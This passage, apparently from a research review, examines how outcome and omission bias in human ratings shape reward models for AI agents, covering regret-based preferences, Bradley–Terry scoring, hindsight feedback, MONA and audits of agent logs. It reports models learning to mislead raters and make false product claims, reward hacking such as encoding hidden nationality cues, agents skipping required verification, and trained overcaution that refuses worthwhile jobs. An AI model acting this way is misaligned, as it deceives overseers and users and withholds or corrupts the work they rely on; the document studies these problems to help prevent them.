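| Did nothing, and the disk held out | 0 | −8 | 4 | 12 |
| Did nothing, and the server failed | −20 | −28 | −16 | 12 |
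| Cut off the faulty deletion | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial return scores cutting off the faulty deletion no higher than standing by while the server fails. The change in expected return corrects this because it accounts for the emergency the agent started in. But it still ranks the lucky deletion above everything else, and only regret gives the lucky and unlucky deletions the same score. A rater can therefore be fair to an agent that limits damage and still overrate one that gets lucky.

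Knox and colleagues also prove that choices based only on results can fail to show whether a risk was worth taking. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is only 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should refuse. In both cases, a rater who always picks the better result ranks a win first, the safe option second and a loss third, so even an unlimited number of these choices wouldn't reveal which gamble was worth taking. A rater who judged by regret would prefer the gamble in the first case, even when it lost, and the safe option in the second.

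The proof assumes that raters always choose consistently. Real raters are less consistent when two results are close, so the share who prefer each result gives some information about how much better it was. How much of this information a reward model recovers depends on its training.

### A car that escapes with a scrape

Knox and colleagues use two short segments of a speeding car to show how regret and partial return can disagree even without luck. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't reached it when the segment ends, so it has lost no reward and its partial return is 0. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape, for which it loses some reward. The car that is about to crash therefore has the higher partial return, but the car that escaped has the lower regret.

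The escape limits the damage. Suppose that a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −100. The escaping car gets −1, the best total it could have achieved, so its regret is 0. The other car was safe at the start and could have kept its total at 0. If the crash has become unavoidable by the end of the segment, its regret is 100.

The problem arises partly because the segment stops just before the crash. If it ran for another second, the partial return would include the crash too, and both scores would favor the escape. Developers can avoid this error by having raters judge complete runs, but only if the harm occurs before the run ends. Raters would still overlook a missing file that nobody tries to open until the next month.

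Longer segments don't help when the two agents start from different positions. The agent that interrupted the faulty deletion has a partial return of −20 no matter how long the rater watches, and the agent doing a routine cleanup has 8. Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers will prefer the car that escaped, which seems likely, but the car is an illustration and they didn't test it on raters.

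### Choices in a world without chance

Knox and colleagues tested which score people use in a simpler task. Volunteers recruited online learned to steer a delivery van around a map of 100 squares. The van gained 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the trip. It lost 1 or 2 with each move, depending on the road surface, and the map had coins that added 1 and roadblocks that took away 1. The volunteers then compared pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

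Cross-entropy loss measures how well each preference model predicted these choices, with lower values meaning better predictions. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice a volunteer actually made. Regret was the better predictor, but neither model came close to explaining everything people did.

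Volunteers cared about where a path led as well as what it earned. When Knox and colleagues held the difference in partial return constant, volunteers still tended to choose the path that left the van in a better position. This helps agents that limit damage, because a rater who considers what lies ahead can see that a small loss was worth accepting.

The van's moves had no random effects, so the result doesn't show that people ignore luck. Without luck, regret and the change in expected return give identical scores. Raters who judge the agent's decisions would therefore have made the same choices on this map as raters who judge how well off the agent ends up, though only the latter would overrate a lucky deletion.

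Later researchers have sometimes drawn broader conclusions from this finding. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites it as the reason simulated raters should judge by regret. In a task with chance, these raters would have no outcome bias, unlike the people who judged bets on a roulette wheel.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people compare what happened with what could have happened. Raters may therefore, on this view, prefer a decision with a lower payoff if it would have turned out well in most other circumstances. They base this on psychological research into how people imagine alternatives, but their own experiments test a training method. Imagining alternatives doesn't always lead people to judge the decision itself. In Baron and Hershey's roulette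 experiment, it led participants to mark down people who had sensibly refused a gamble that would have won.

People's preferences can also depart from partial return for reasons unrelated to decision quality. In a robotics experiment from *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments with the total reward printed above each one. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower total because the robot in the other one looked clumsy or indirect. An agent that opens many folders before deleting anything may also look clumsy to raters.

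### Showing raters a number, or training them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked whether researchers could change how people choose, instead of searching for a formula that fits their choices. They used the delivery map again and tried to get one group of raters to choose by partial return and another by regret, with a third group as a control. The 2025 abstract describes three studies, and the revised paper adds two follow-ups. The table gives the share of choices that agreed with each score, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

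| What the researchers did | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score next to each path | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained raters to use the score | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained raters, then gave them a different task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

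Displaying the score had a large effect on raters, although nobody told them to use it. They moved towards partial return as readily as towards regret, so a developer who prints "task completed" or a final test score above each trajectory may be pushing raters to judge by results. Developers of real agents usually can't calculate regret, because that requires the true reward function, but they could estimate it by rerunning the agent's options many times.

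Training took more effort, since raters had to learn to calculate the score and practice on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12 of them. Raters who learned regret agreed more often that the path with the better score was the better path, averaging 6.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for those who learned partial return. So at least in this simple world, people can be taught to look beyond the immediate result using a standard they usually agree with.

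Training in regret didn't carry over to a new task, however. In a follow-up, raters learned to use regret on the delivery map and then compared the paths of a spaceship in a new world with different rewards. Their agreement with regret was 72.6%, compared with 72.9% for people without this training. Training in partial return did carry over, raising agreement from 60.0% to 86.3%.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second world wore people out. In support of this, raters trained in regret found it harder to concentrate (2.4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, compared with 1.2) and rated themselves worse at working out the score (4.6 compared with 6.0). Training also had less room to help because the control group's judgments already agreed with regret fairly often. Most raters of AI agents likewise learn from a few worked examples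 and then judge tasks that the examples didn't cover. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic, but they haven't tested this.

A less obvious problem is that the raters learned a calculation that counts luck when outcomes depend on chance. For simplicity, the researchers taught them to compare the "biggest possible final score" after each path, meaning the rewards so far plus the most the van could still earn. This is equivalent to regret on a map without chance, but when chance is involved it is equivalent to the change in expected return, which includes luck. A rater who applied this method to the full-disk example would give the lucky deletion 10 and the checked deletion 8. The displayed scores in the first experiment had the same flaw. To reuse this training, a developer would have to teach raters to ask what the agent could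 expect from its action before anyone knew the result.

### Asking which decision was better

Changing the question takes much less effort than training raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked a control group "Which path do you prefer?" They asked a second group which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage judgments by partial return, and agreement with partial return rose by about ten percentage points. They asked a third group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgments by regret, but this made no significant difference.

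The van's moves still had no random effects, so the third group had no luck to ignore. A follow-up therefore used a map with tunnels. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one chosen at random, at no cost. Entering a tunnel is a good gamble when the van is far from its destination, since it may save a long drive, and a bad one when the van is close. A van can enter a tunnel when it is a bad gamble and still come out in a better place, much as an agent can delete files without checking and do no harm.

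Three groups of ten people each compared up to 50 pairs of paths per person. Again, one group said which path it preferred, and another said which path reflected better decision-making. The question about decision-making had no significant effect. By the likelihood measure, that group's choices fitted regret slightly better than the control group's (*p* = 0.41), but a smaller share of them agreed with regret (61.2%, compared with 65.9%). If asking about decisions were enough to remove outcome bias, this group's choices should have matched regret clearly better than the control group's.

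This is only one small experiment and can't rule out a modest benefit. Regret and the change in expected return differ only for paths that enter a tunnel, so comparisons between ordinary paths provide no evidence about luck. But the result fits Baron and Hershey's surgery experiment, in which outcomes affected the ratings even though the question was about the physician's thinking.

The third group was asked a different question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" This wording was meant to steer people towards the change in expected return by making them think about where the van ended up as well as what it had earned. Agreement with that score rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%, which was not significant. Unexpectedly, the group's choices became significantly more likely under the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report this result as *p* < 0.05 in their main text and *p* <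 0.01 in an appendix.

The shift may have occurred because "to start with" made people imagine choosing a path before the trip, when nobody could know where a tunnel would lead. In Martin and Cushman's dice game, people who had to decide whether to play another round with someone also paid more attention to that person's choice than to the roll. But nobody predicted the shift in the tunnel experiment, and the researchers ran several tests, so it may be a coincidence. Their tests also treat each comparison as independent evidence, although every rater made dozens of comparisons. With ten people in a group, the habits of one or two could produce a difference that looks significant.

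These groups may also be more attentive than ordinary raters. In the earlier experiment on question wording, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded data from 33 of the 60 people for failing a comprehension test or preferring a path that ended in a collision with a sheep. In the group asked the question about decision-making, they discarded 13 of 22. Agent developers can screen their raters too, but a long software log is much harder to understand than a van moving on a grid.

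A fuller instruction may work better than a single question. In *Lessons from Luck* (2026), language models wrote lessons for their own future use after a run that had succeeded or failed by chance. Adding three sentences about decision quality to the writing instruction made models less likely to choose the less reliable tool after an unlucky failure; they then chose it 7.5% of the time. The experiment studied models learning from experience, so it is at best a hint about what might help people.

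Developers would have to test any new wording, because small changes can have unintended effects. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey of 15 people whose harm ratings shifted by about 18 points on average, on a 100-point scale, when a prompt was reworded without changing its meaning. The survey tested only two pairs of prompts, and the shift was significant for just one.

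A more direct test of luck would use the tunnels differently. Raters would compare a van that drives sensibly to its destination with one that enters a tunnel when it shouldn't. For some raters the second van would come out beside the destination, and for others far away. The difference between the two groups' choices would measure outcome bias, and researchers could then try to shrink it with new questions or instructions. Recent work on chance in reward learning has mostly not involved people. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences over the range of results that a robot's action could have, but all its raters are simulated, and they give too much weight to rare collisions. If real raters do the same when they see the odds, they may be too harsh on reasonable risks, so a test should also include some risks worth taking.

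### What raters believe about the agent

A rater who judges by regret has to know which available action was best, and raters can be wrong about this. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Someone who thinks the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right may prefer to see it walk left, away from the treasure. If the grid has no such shortcut, an algorithm designed on the assumption that the rater knows this will infer that the rater values the left edge for its own sake.

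Marklund and Van Roy propose the *bootstrapped return*, a score that allows for such mistakes. It adds the rater's own estimate of future rewards to the partial return, so an algorithm can separate what raters want from what they believe. *SP3O* (2026) also seeks a compromise between partial return and regret, because raters in complicated environments may not know enough to judge by regret. Neither approach is designed to remove luck. With the bootstrapped return, a lucky deletion still scores 10 and a checked one scores 8, because no further reward is available after either.

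In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that raters' beliefs about what an agent can do play a key role in which behavior the raters prefer. They also ask what raters should ideally believe about an agent.

Such a belief can change how a rater judges the disk example. Suppose the rater believes that the agent can restore most of what it deletes, so that a mistake has a value of −10 instead of −100. The expected value of deleting without checking is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, the same as for checking first. Rating the two choices equally is fair if the belief is true, but otherwise the rater gives the agent full marks for deleting without checking, which has a regret of 9.

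Raters may form beliefs about an agent's abilities from the trajectories they read. A rater who sees ten unchecked deletions go well could come to believe that the agent knows which files are safe to delete, and then see the eleventh as skillful. A developer can correct this by telling raters what the agent can see and undo, for example that it has no access to backups and can't tell from a folder's name whether anyone still uses it.

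## What a reward model learns about risk from such ratings

A reward model combines thousands of ratings into one score for each kind of behavior. The harm from a biased rating therefore depends on how the model combines them, especially on whether the rating of one disaster can outweigh the ratings of nine lucky escapes.

### Comparisons count wins and ignore their size

The formula that turns scores into choices also works backwards. Developers know it as the Bradley–Terry model. If raters choose behavior 1 over behavior 2 with probability *p*, the scores *r* that fit their choices best satisfy

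*r*₁ − *r*₂ = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Suppose an unchecked deletion yields 10 nine times out of ten and −100 otherwise, while a checked deletion always yields 8. Raters who always pick the better result will prefer the unchecked deletion in 90% of comparisons. A reward model that scores the action without seeing its result will therefore rate the unchecked deletion higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, although its expected value is 9 lower. A larger loss would not change the difference in scores, because the comparisons record only which result was better.

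Real raters are unlikely to be this extreme. In the roulette experiment, people preferred the sure sum even to a winning gamble. Suppose raters judge a share *q* of comparisons by the result and the rest by decision quality. They then prefer the unchecked deletion in 0.9*q* of comparisons, which is more than half only if *q* is above about 56%. Below that, outcome bias weakens the overall preference for the checked deletion but doesn't reverse it.

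Giving the reward model the result as well can work when raters hardly care about the small gain from skipping the check, but it fails when they consistently notice that gain. The model would score lucky runs high and disasters low, and training would average the two. For the average to favor checking, the disaster's score must fall below the checked run's by more than nine times as much as the lucky run's score exceeds it. On the Bradley–Terry scale, multiplying a gap by nine raises the odds to the ninth power. If raters prefer the lucky run to the checked run three times out of four, odds of 3 to 1, they would have to prefer the checked run to the disaster by odds of more than 3⁹, or about 20,000, to 1. If they prefer the lucky run only 60% of the time, odds of about 38 to 1 are enough.

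Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that how often people choose one answer over another doesn't show how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious mistake, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements about the same weight. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can reliably find the best model from win-or-lose comparisons alone, because such data don't show how to trade a gain on one task against a loss on another.

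Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and to fit the score differences to those amounts by least squares. In the disk example, a rater would pay 2 to have the lucky run instead of the checked one, and 108 to have the checked run instead of the disaster. With a 10% chance of disaster, the average is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 108 = −9, which is the true difference in expected value. The reward model can therefore learn the correct difference even from raters who judge purely by results, as long as they report how much better one response is than the other and the ratings include enough disasters.

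Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgments of pairs of chatbot responses from five people. Raters reported that each judgment took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the plain choices. Some of that advantage must come from the first model being trained and tested on the same kind of answer. The raters also didn't have to pay the amounts they gave, and hardly any pairs of chatbot responses differ as much as a cleared disk and a destroyed archive. A rater of agents would have to assign one error an amount 54 times as large as the other's, and nobody has tested whether people do this consistently.

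### Ratings on a scale

A five-point scale records only a little more than which action won a comparison. Suppose raters give an unchecked deletion 5 when it turns out harmless and 1 when it ends in disaster, and give a checked deletion 4. If 90% of unchecked deletions are harmless, they average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The training signal then wrongly favors not checking, even though the raters' order is defensible in every case. To bring the average down to 4, raters would have to give the disaster −5, but the scale stops at 1.

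Scores without a limit would solve the problem over enough runs. If the scores were the actual results, a single disaster in 20 unchecked deletions would lower the average score for those deletions to 4.5, below the 8 for checking. The chance of seeing no disaster is 12% in 20 runs and 0.5% in 50.

Averaging results only helps reveal common risks, so developers can rely on it less when an accident matters more for its severity than its frequency. If the disaster were a hundred times rarer and a hundred times worse, the gamble would be nearly as bad, but there would be a 61% chance of seeing no disaster in 500 runs.

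### Luck as hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of what happens when ratings depend on *hidden context*, their term for information the reward model doesn't receive. This may be the rater's identity, mood or understanding of the instructions. In the disk example, it is the role of chance in how the run turned out.

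They prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that raters prefer an option to the other options. The table applies this to raters who compare results, with every pair of options compared equally often.

| Option | Average share of comparisons won | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without checking | 90% | −1 |
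| Check, then delete | 55% | 8 |
| Do nothing | 5% | −4 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. This saves most users a small annoyance but seriously harms a few. Similarly, a careless deletion might bring a small gain in nine runs and a heavy loss in the tenth.

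A majority of sensible raters doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking either. Suppose raters judge only half the comparisons by the result and the rest by expected value. The checked deletion now beats the unchecked one 55% of the time. Add a quicker check that always yields 9, and most raters still prefer the option with the higher expected value in every pair. Yet on average the quick check wins 85% of its comparisons, the unchecked deletion 62% and the ordinary check 52%, because the ordinary check always loses to the quick one. An agent will use the quick check if it can, but where only the ordinary check is available, the reward model favors skipping it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, and that no method can always recover expected values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

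They also find that the ranking normally matches expected value if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option. Ordinary inattention may add noise of this kind, but luck doesn't, because a checked deletion involves no luck while an unchecked one involves a great deal, with one rare result causing almost all of the damage.

The theorem describes an idealized reward model with a fixed set of options. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an objection by Dai and Fleisig that voters choose among a few separate candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous range of related outputs and changes as developers collect more data. Real reward models may therefore depart from the Borda count, but the objection gives no reason to think they are closer to expected value.

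Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each option, then judging options by the bottom of that range. They tested this on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Using the lowest 1% of the predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

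An unchecked deletion should have a wide range too. A one-in-ten disaster would appear at the low end of that range, but a one-in-a-thousand disaster might be too rare to appear. Judging every action by its worst plausible result would also penalize risks worth taking, so a developer who uses this method may get a more passive agent.

### Copying the lucky runs

Some training methods skip the reward model and have the agent imitate runs that ended well. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, study a popular version, in which a model learns to predict which action came before a given result. The developer then specifies a good result, and the agent takes the action the model predicts. This method assumes that whatever preceded success was the right way to achieve it.

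Their simplest test offers a choice between a certain reward of 1 and two gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If the training data contain each action equally often, a third of the runs that earned exactly 1 come from this gamble. A model that copies those runs will gamble a third of the time and average −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17, although the certain option always pays 1. More data won't help, because the runs it copies never include the gamble's losses.

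The same thing happens with the full disk. If a developer starts with 100 checked and 100 unchecked deletions and keeps only the runs without damage, all 100 checked runs and 90 unchecked ones remain. An agent that copies these runs will skip the check 47% of the time, for an expected value of 3.7 instead of the 8 it would get by always checking. If the developer keeps only results of 10, every remaining run is unchecked.

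Paster and colleagues group runs by what the agent did and replace each run's result with the average for its group. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, this raised the best success rate from 57% to 81%. In the disk example, every unchecked deletion would score −1, however it ended. No human raters took part in these experiments, and the method needs a good model of how the environment responds. Grouping is also harder when each trajectory is a long and nearly unique series of commands. But a developer who fine-tunes an agent on runs that raters approved also selects for luck, and could at least check whether the rejected runs contain the same decisions.

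### Passive and damage-limiting agents

Omission bias matters most when both agents' runs end badly, so its effect on training is easiest to see in an emergency.

Suppose a server has a 90% chance of failing unless it is repaired. One agent attempts a repair, which works 40% of the time, and another does nothing. If a failure scores −20 and survival scores 0, the expected value is −12 for attempting the repair and −18 for doing nothing. Suppose also that raters prefer the repair whenever it works, and prefer doing nothing when the repair fails and the unrepaired server survives by luck. Both agents fail in the remaining 54% of comparisons, so what the reward model learns depends on how often raters prefer each agent in those cases.

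| When both agents fail, raters prefer the passive one | Share of all comparisons the repair wins | Score of the repair minus score of standing by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time (no omission bias) | 67% | 0.71 |
| 62% of the time | 61% | 0.43 |
| Always | 40% | −0.41 |

The middle row uses the average size of omission bias from the meta-analysis of experiments on people. A bias of that size weakens the case for the repair but doesn't overturn it. To overturn it, raters would have to favor the passive agent in more than 81% of double failures.

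The rating scale can also make an agent too cautious. Participants in the medical experiments often treated doing nothing as neither good nor bad. Suppose that raters give any passive run a 3, a successful action a 5 and a failed one a 1. An agent trained on these ratings gains by acting only if its chance of success is above 50%. But if success is actually worth 10, failure −10 and doing nothing −4, acting is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 30%. The agent would learn to refuse jobs with a 30% to 50% chance of success, and its low failure rate would make it look dependable.

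A reward model can fail to learn the value of limiting damage because of which runs raters compare. Raters who judge by results prefer a routine cleanup both to a run in which the agent interrupted a faulty deletion and to one in which it stood by while the faulty program destroyed 100 items. If they are 95% consistent, the reward model scores both emergency runs ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, below the cleanup and has no basis for ranking one above the other. Thousands more such pairs would not help. Comparing the two emergency runs directly, at the same consistency, would put the interruption 2.9 ahead.

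A low score for emergencies in general is harmless if the agent can't choose its starting point, because the score of every option in the emergency drops by the same amount. It becomes harmful if the reward model associates the low score with interrupting a program, or if the agent can avoid finding out that anything is wrong.

### The case for letting raters see the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong case for showing results to raters, although everything so far suggests hiding them. Raters who don't see what an action led to must predict it, and an AI system can influence their predictions. Training then rewards the system for raising expectations, whether or not it meets them. The paper proposes *hindsight feedback*, in which raters judge only after seeing the consequences, real or simulated.

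Their main test is set in an online shop. A customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and sees three options without their details. A chatbot that can see the details answers questions, and the customer then buys something or leaves. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable option scores 1.

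Liang and colleagues had a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customer and compare the service in pairs of shops. With immediate feedback, it made the comparison before it was told whether the purchase was suitable, and with hindsight feedback it did so afterwards. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons per task and used them to train smaller models as chatbots. They then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained chatbots. The participants rated the service before and after they learned what they had bought, and buyers could return the item.

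| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

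The simulated and human results are consistent, even though they come from different chatbots and training algorithms. As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose while true utility fell, because the chatbot learned to claim features that products didn't have. Hindsight feedback largely removed the incentive to make these false claims. It worked almost as well when the small chatbot's own model simulated the consequences (true utility was 0.12), so the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate.

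People tested the finished chatbots but did not supply the ratings that trained them. Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer on ten scenarios, and its preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 people every time. This is reassuring for the shop setting, where the correct verdict is usually obvious once the result is known, but it is little evidence of whether a language model shares people's outcome bias.

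Raters who see a good result still need to know what else was possible. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had one for $950 and one for $770, but a chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it, found that it had adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain, because customers in this version learned only about the item they bought.

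### Deception and luck call for opposite remedies

Hindsight worked in the shop because customers learned from the result information the chatbot already had, which Baron and Hershey call actor information. Whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on chance. But a rater who has watched an agent skip a check, and who knows the odds, learns from the result only whether the agent was lucky.

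Liang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this second case. They prove that the more of the future raters see, the closer their choices come to those of an ideal rater who sees all of it. But this ideal rater compares the total rewards of the two runs that took place, so it would also pick a lucky deletion worth 10 over a checked one worth 8.

Raters need some protection from being misled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. On questions about long texts, raters had three minutes and could consult the text. After training with a reward model built for the task, they accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%, while the model hardly became more accurate. On programming problems, raters had ten minutes and could run the code, but the share of wrong programs they accepted still rose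 by 18 percentage points.

The programming result also matters for hindsight feedback, because an incomplete view of the consequences can mislead raters as badly as no view at all. The raters could see results, but they wrote only a few simple tests. The training reward imitated them by checking whether a program passed the two simplest tests available, and the model learned to write programs that passed such tests and failed harder ones.

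Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, go further and argue that actual results should have no influence on approval. They want to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. An agent rewarded for results can learn a series of steps that each look harmless but together corrupt the measurement. In their method, the reward for a step is any immediate reward plus an overseer's prediction of how much the step improves later prospects. Training optimizes each step only for its own reward, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick for later.

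One experiment compared rating an agent's work by reading it with rating it by its results. The agent had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan from the rewritten text. By design, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. When another model rated the rewritten text by reading it, nationality stopped affecting the decisions. When the rating instead depended on how well a fixed copy of the agent decided from that text, the agent learned to encode nationality in its tone.

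Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight feedback targets sycophancy, where a single answer flatters the user, and say that their own method can't prevent this. They object that hindsight feedback leaves room for tricks spread over several steps. They also admit that an agent trained with their method can only follow plans its overseer understands, so it won't discover surprisingly good ones. In early 2025, they didn't recommend their method for existing systems.

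Another possible drawback is that the agent appears passive. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took a simulated box-pushing game from the original MONA work and replaced its perfect overseer with a learned one. Under ordinary training, the agent had cheated in 91.5% of runs. The best learned overseer eliminated cheating, but the agent completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work, so the agent may have needed more training.

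Having raters approve actions in advance also keeps luck out of the ratings, but the ratings' accuracy depends on what raters know. A rater who believes an agent's false assurance that the files are worthless will misjudge the action every time, whereas seeing the outcome would correct that rater one time in ten.

Reruns offer a compromise for tasks like the disk task. If raters see the average result of 100 reruns, the unchecked deletion will look better than the checked one only about three times in 10,000. But the loan experiment also computed approval by playing out the rest of the task, so reruns don't protect against an agent that manipulates the measurement. They suit cases where the developer can count lost files in a way the agent can't interfere with. If the agent writes the tests or the report used to measure its success, judging the plan beforehand is safer.

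### When judgments of decisions become rewards

Even if a developer gets raters to judge only decisions, most training software still treats their ratings as if they had added up rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) work out the consequences of this mismatch in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

The software then learns the negative of regret and treats it as a reward. In the full-disk example, the reward is 0 for checking first, −9 for deleting without checking and −12 for doing nothing. Knox and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes its total reward will still behave optimally if the best action in every situation scores exactly 0. It may also learn faster, because each score already reflects the long-term value of the action.

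Comparisons between segments of equal length reveal only differences in reward. Adding the same constant to every step leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the ratings don't fix the best action's reward at 0. Suppose the constant comes out at −0.2. A careful run of 55 optimal steps then totals −11. A careless run that finishes in five steps totals −10, with −9 from the careless decision and −1 from the constant, so it scores higher. The agent therefore learns to make the decision the raters condemned, because it ends the task sooner.

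With a constant of +0.2, the agent has the opposite incentive. Opening the same folder again might have a value of −0.1, but the constant raises the reward to +0.1 each time. The agent can keep collecting reward by checking forever and never deleting anything. A developer might blame this on overcautious raters, when the arbitrary constant caused it.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds with artificial raters. They compared agents that added up the learned scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step, a choice that doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the theory correctly predicted which would do better. When the comparisons included steps after the end of a task, each with a reward of 0, the best scores moved closer to 0 but did not reach it.

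According to Knox and colleagues, chatbot developers had mostly avoided the problem by accident. They trained each reply as if it were a separate task, so the scores never accumulated and the constant made no difference. Training that adds up scores over an agent's whole trajectory does not avoid the problem this way. A developer who has taught raters to judge decisions should therefore either let the agent choose by the score of each step or check that the best available step scores close to 0.

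## Audits of agent logs and of automated judges

Most agent benchmarks check only the final state of a database or program, so an agent that skips a required check but still reaches the correct state gets full marks. Researchers have recently reviewed agents' logs to see how often this happens. Their figures range from under a tenth of runs to more than four fifths, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

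### Skipped checks in successful runs

In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) studied customer service agents for a simulated airline. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a reservation, gives its number and says they booked it that morning. The airline's policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent can look up the booking time, but in several runs it accepted the customer's claim without checking. If the claim was true, the database ends up in the right state and the run passes. If it was false, the agent may have canceled a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel.

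The researchers search for such cases in five steps:

1. They find every call in the log that changed the airline's records, such as the cancellation.
2. They load a short program that tests whether the policy allows this kind of call. An earlier tool, ToolGuard, uses a language model to write these programs from the policy document.
3. They run the program with the same details as the agent's call. To test the 24-hour rule, the program has to look up the reservation, which shows that the agent needed this information too.
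4. They search the earlier part of the log for the same lookup, or for another that would have given the same information, such as a list of all the customer's reservations.
5. If they find none and the run ended in the correct state, they count a near-miss.

Each of six models attempted 50 tasks four times, for 200 runs per model.

| Model | Runs that changed the records | Near-misses, as a share of those runs | Near-misses, as a share of all 200 runs |
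|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17.3% | 8.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 8.4% | 6.1% |

Some of the runs that changed records failed, so near-misses make up a larger share of the successful runs than of all the runs that changed records. GPT-5-chat failed 48% of its 200 runs. If it failed equally often in the 98 runs where it changed records, about 51 of those succeeded, and its 17 near-misses would be a third of them. Qwen's low near-miss rate is misleading for the same reason, because it often changed records when it shouldn't have, and counting those failed runs lowers the rate.

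The measure also depends on the program that searches the log. One of the researchers labeled about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7% of them for each of two models. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels perfectly. One written by GPT-5.1-Codex found every near-miss but had enough false positives to raise the measured rates to 17% and 20%.

The check that agents skipped most often was whether a new flight was still available to book. The benchmark originally had no dedicated tool for looking up a flight's status, so the researchers added one. A flight search would also have counted as a check, but some of these near-misses may have happened more because the tool was unfamiliar than because the agents were careless.

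The danger of skipping a lookup depends on what the agent assumes instead. In another of the researchers' examples, a patient booking a clinic appointment mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price. Nearly every agent accepted this without looking it up. This does no harm while patients are honest, but it becomes expensive once people learn that the agent never checks.

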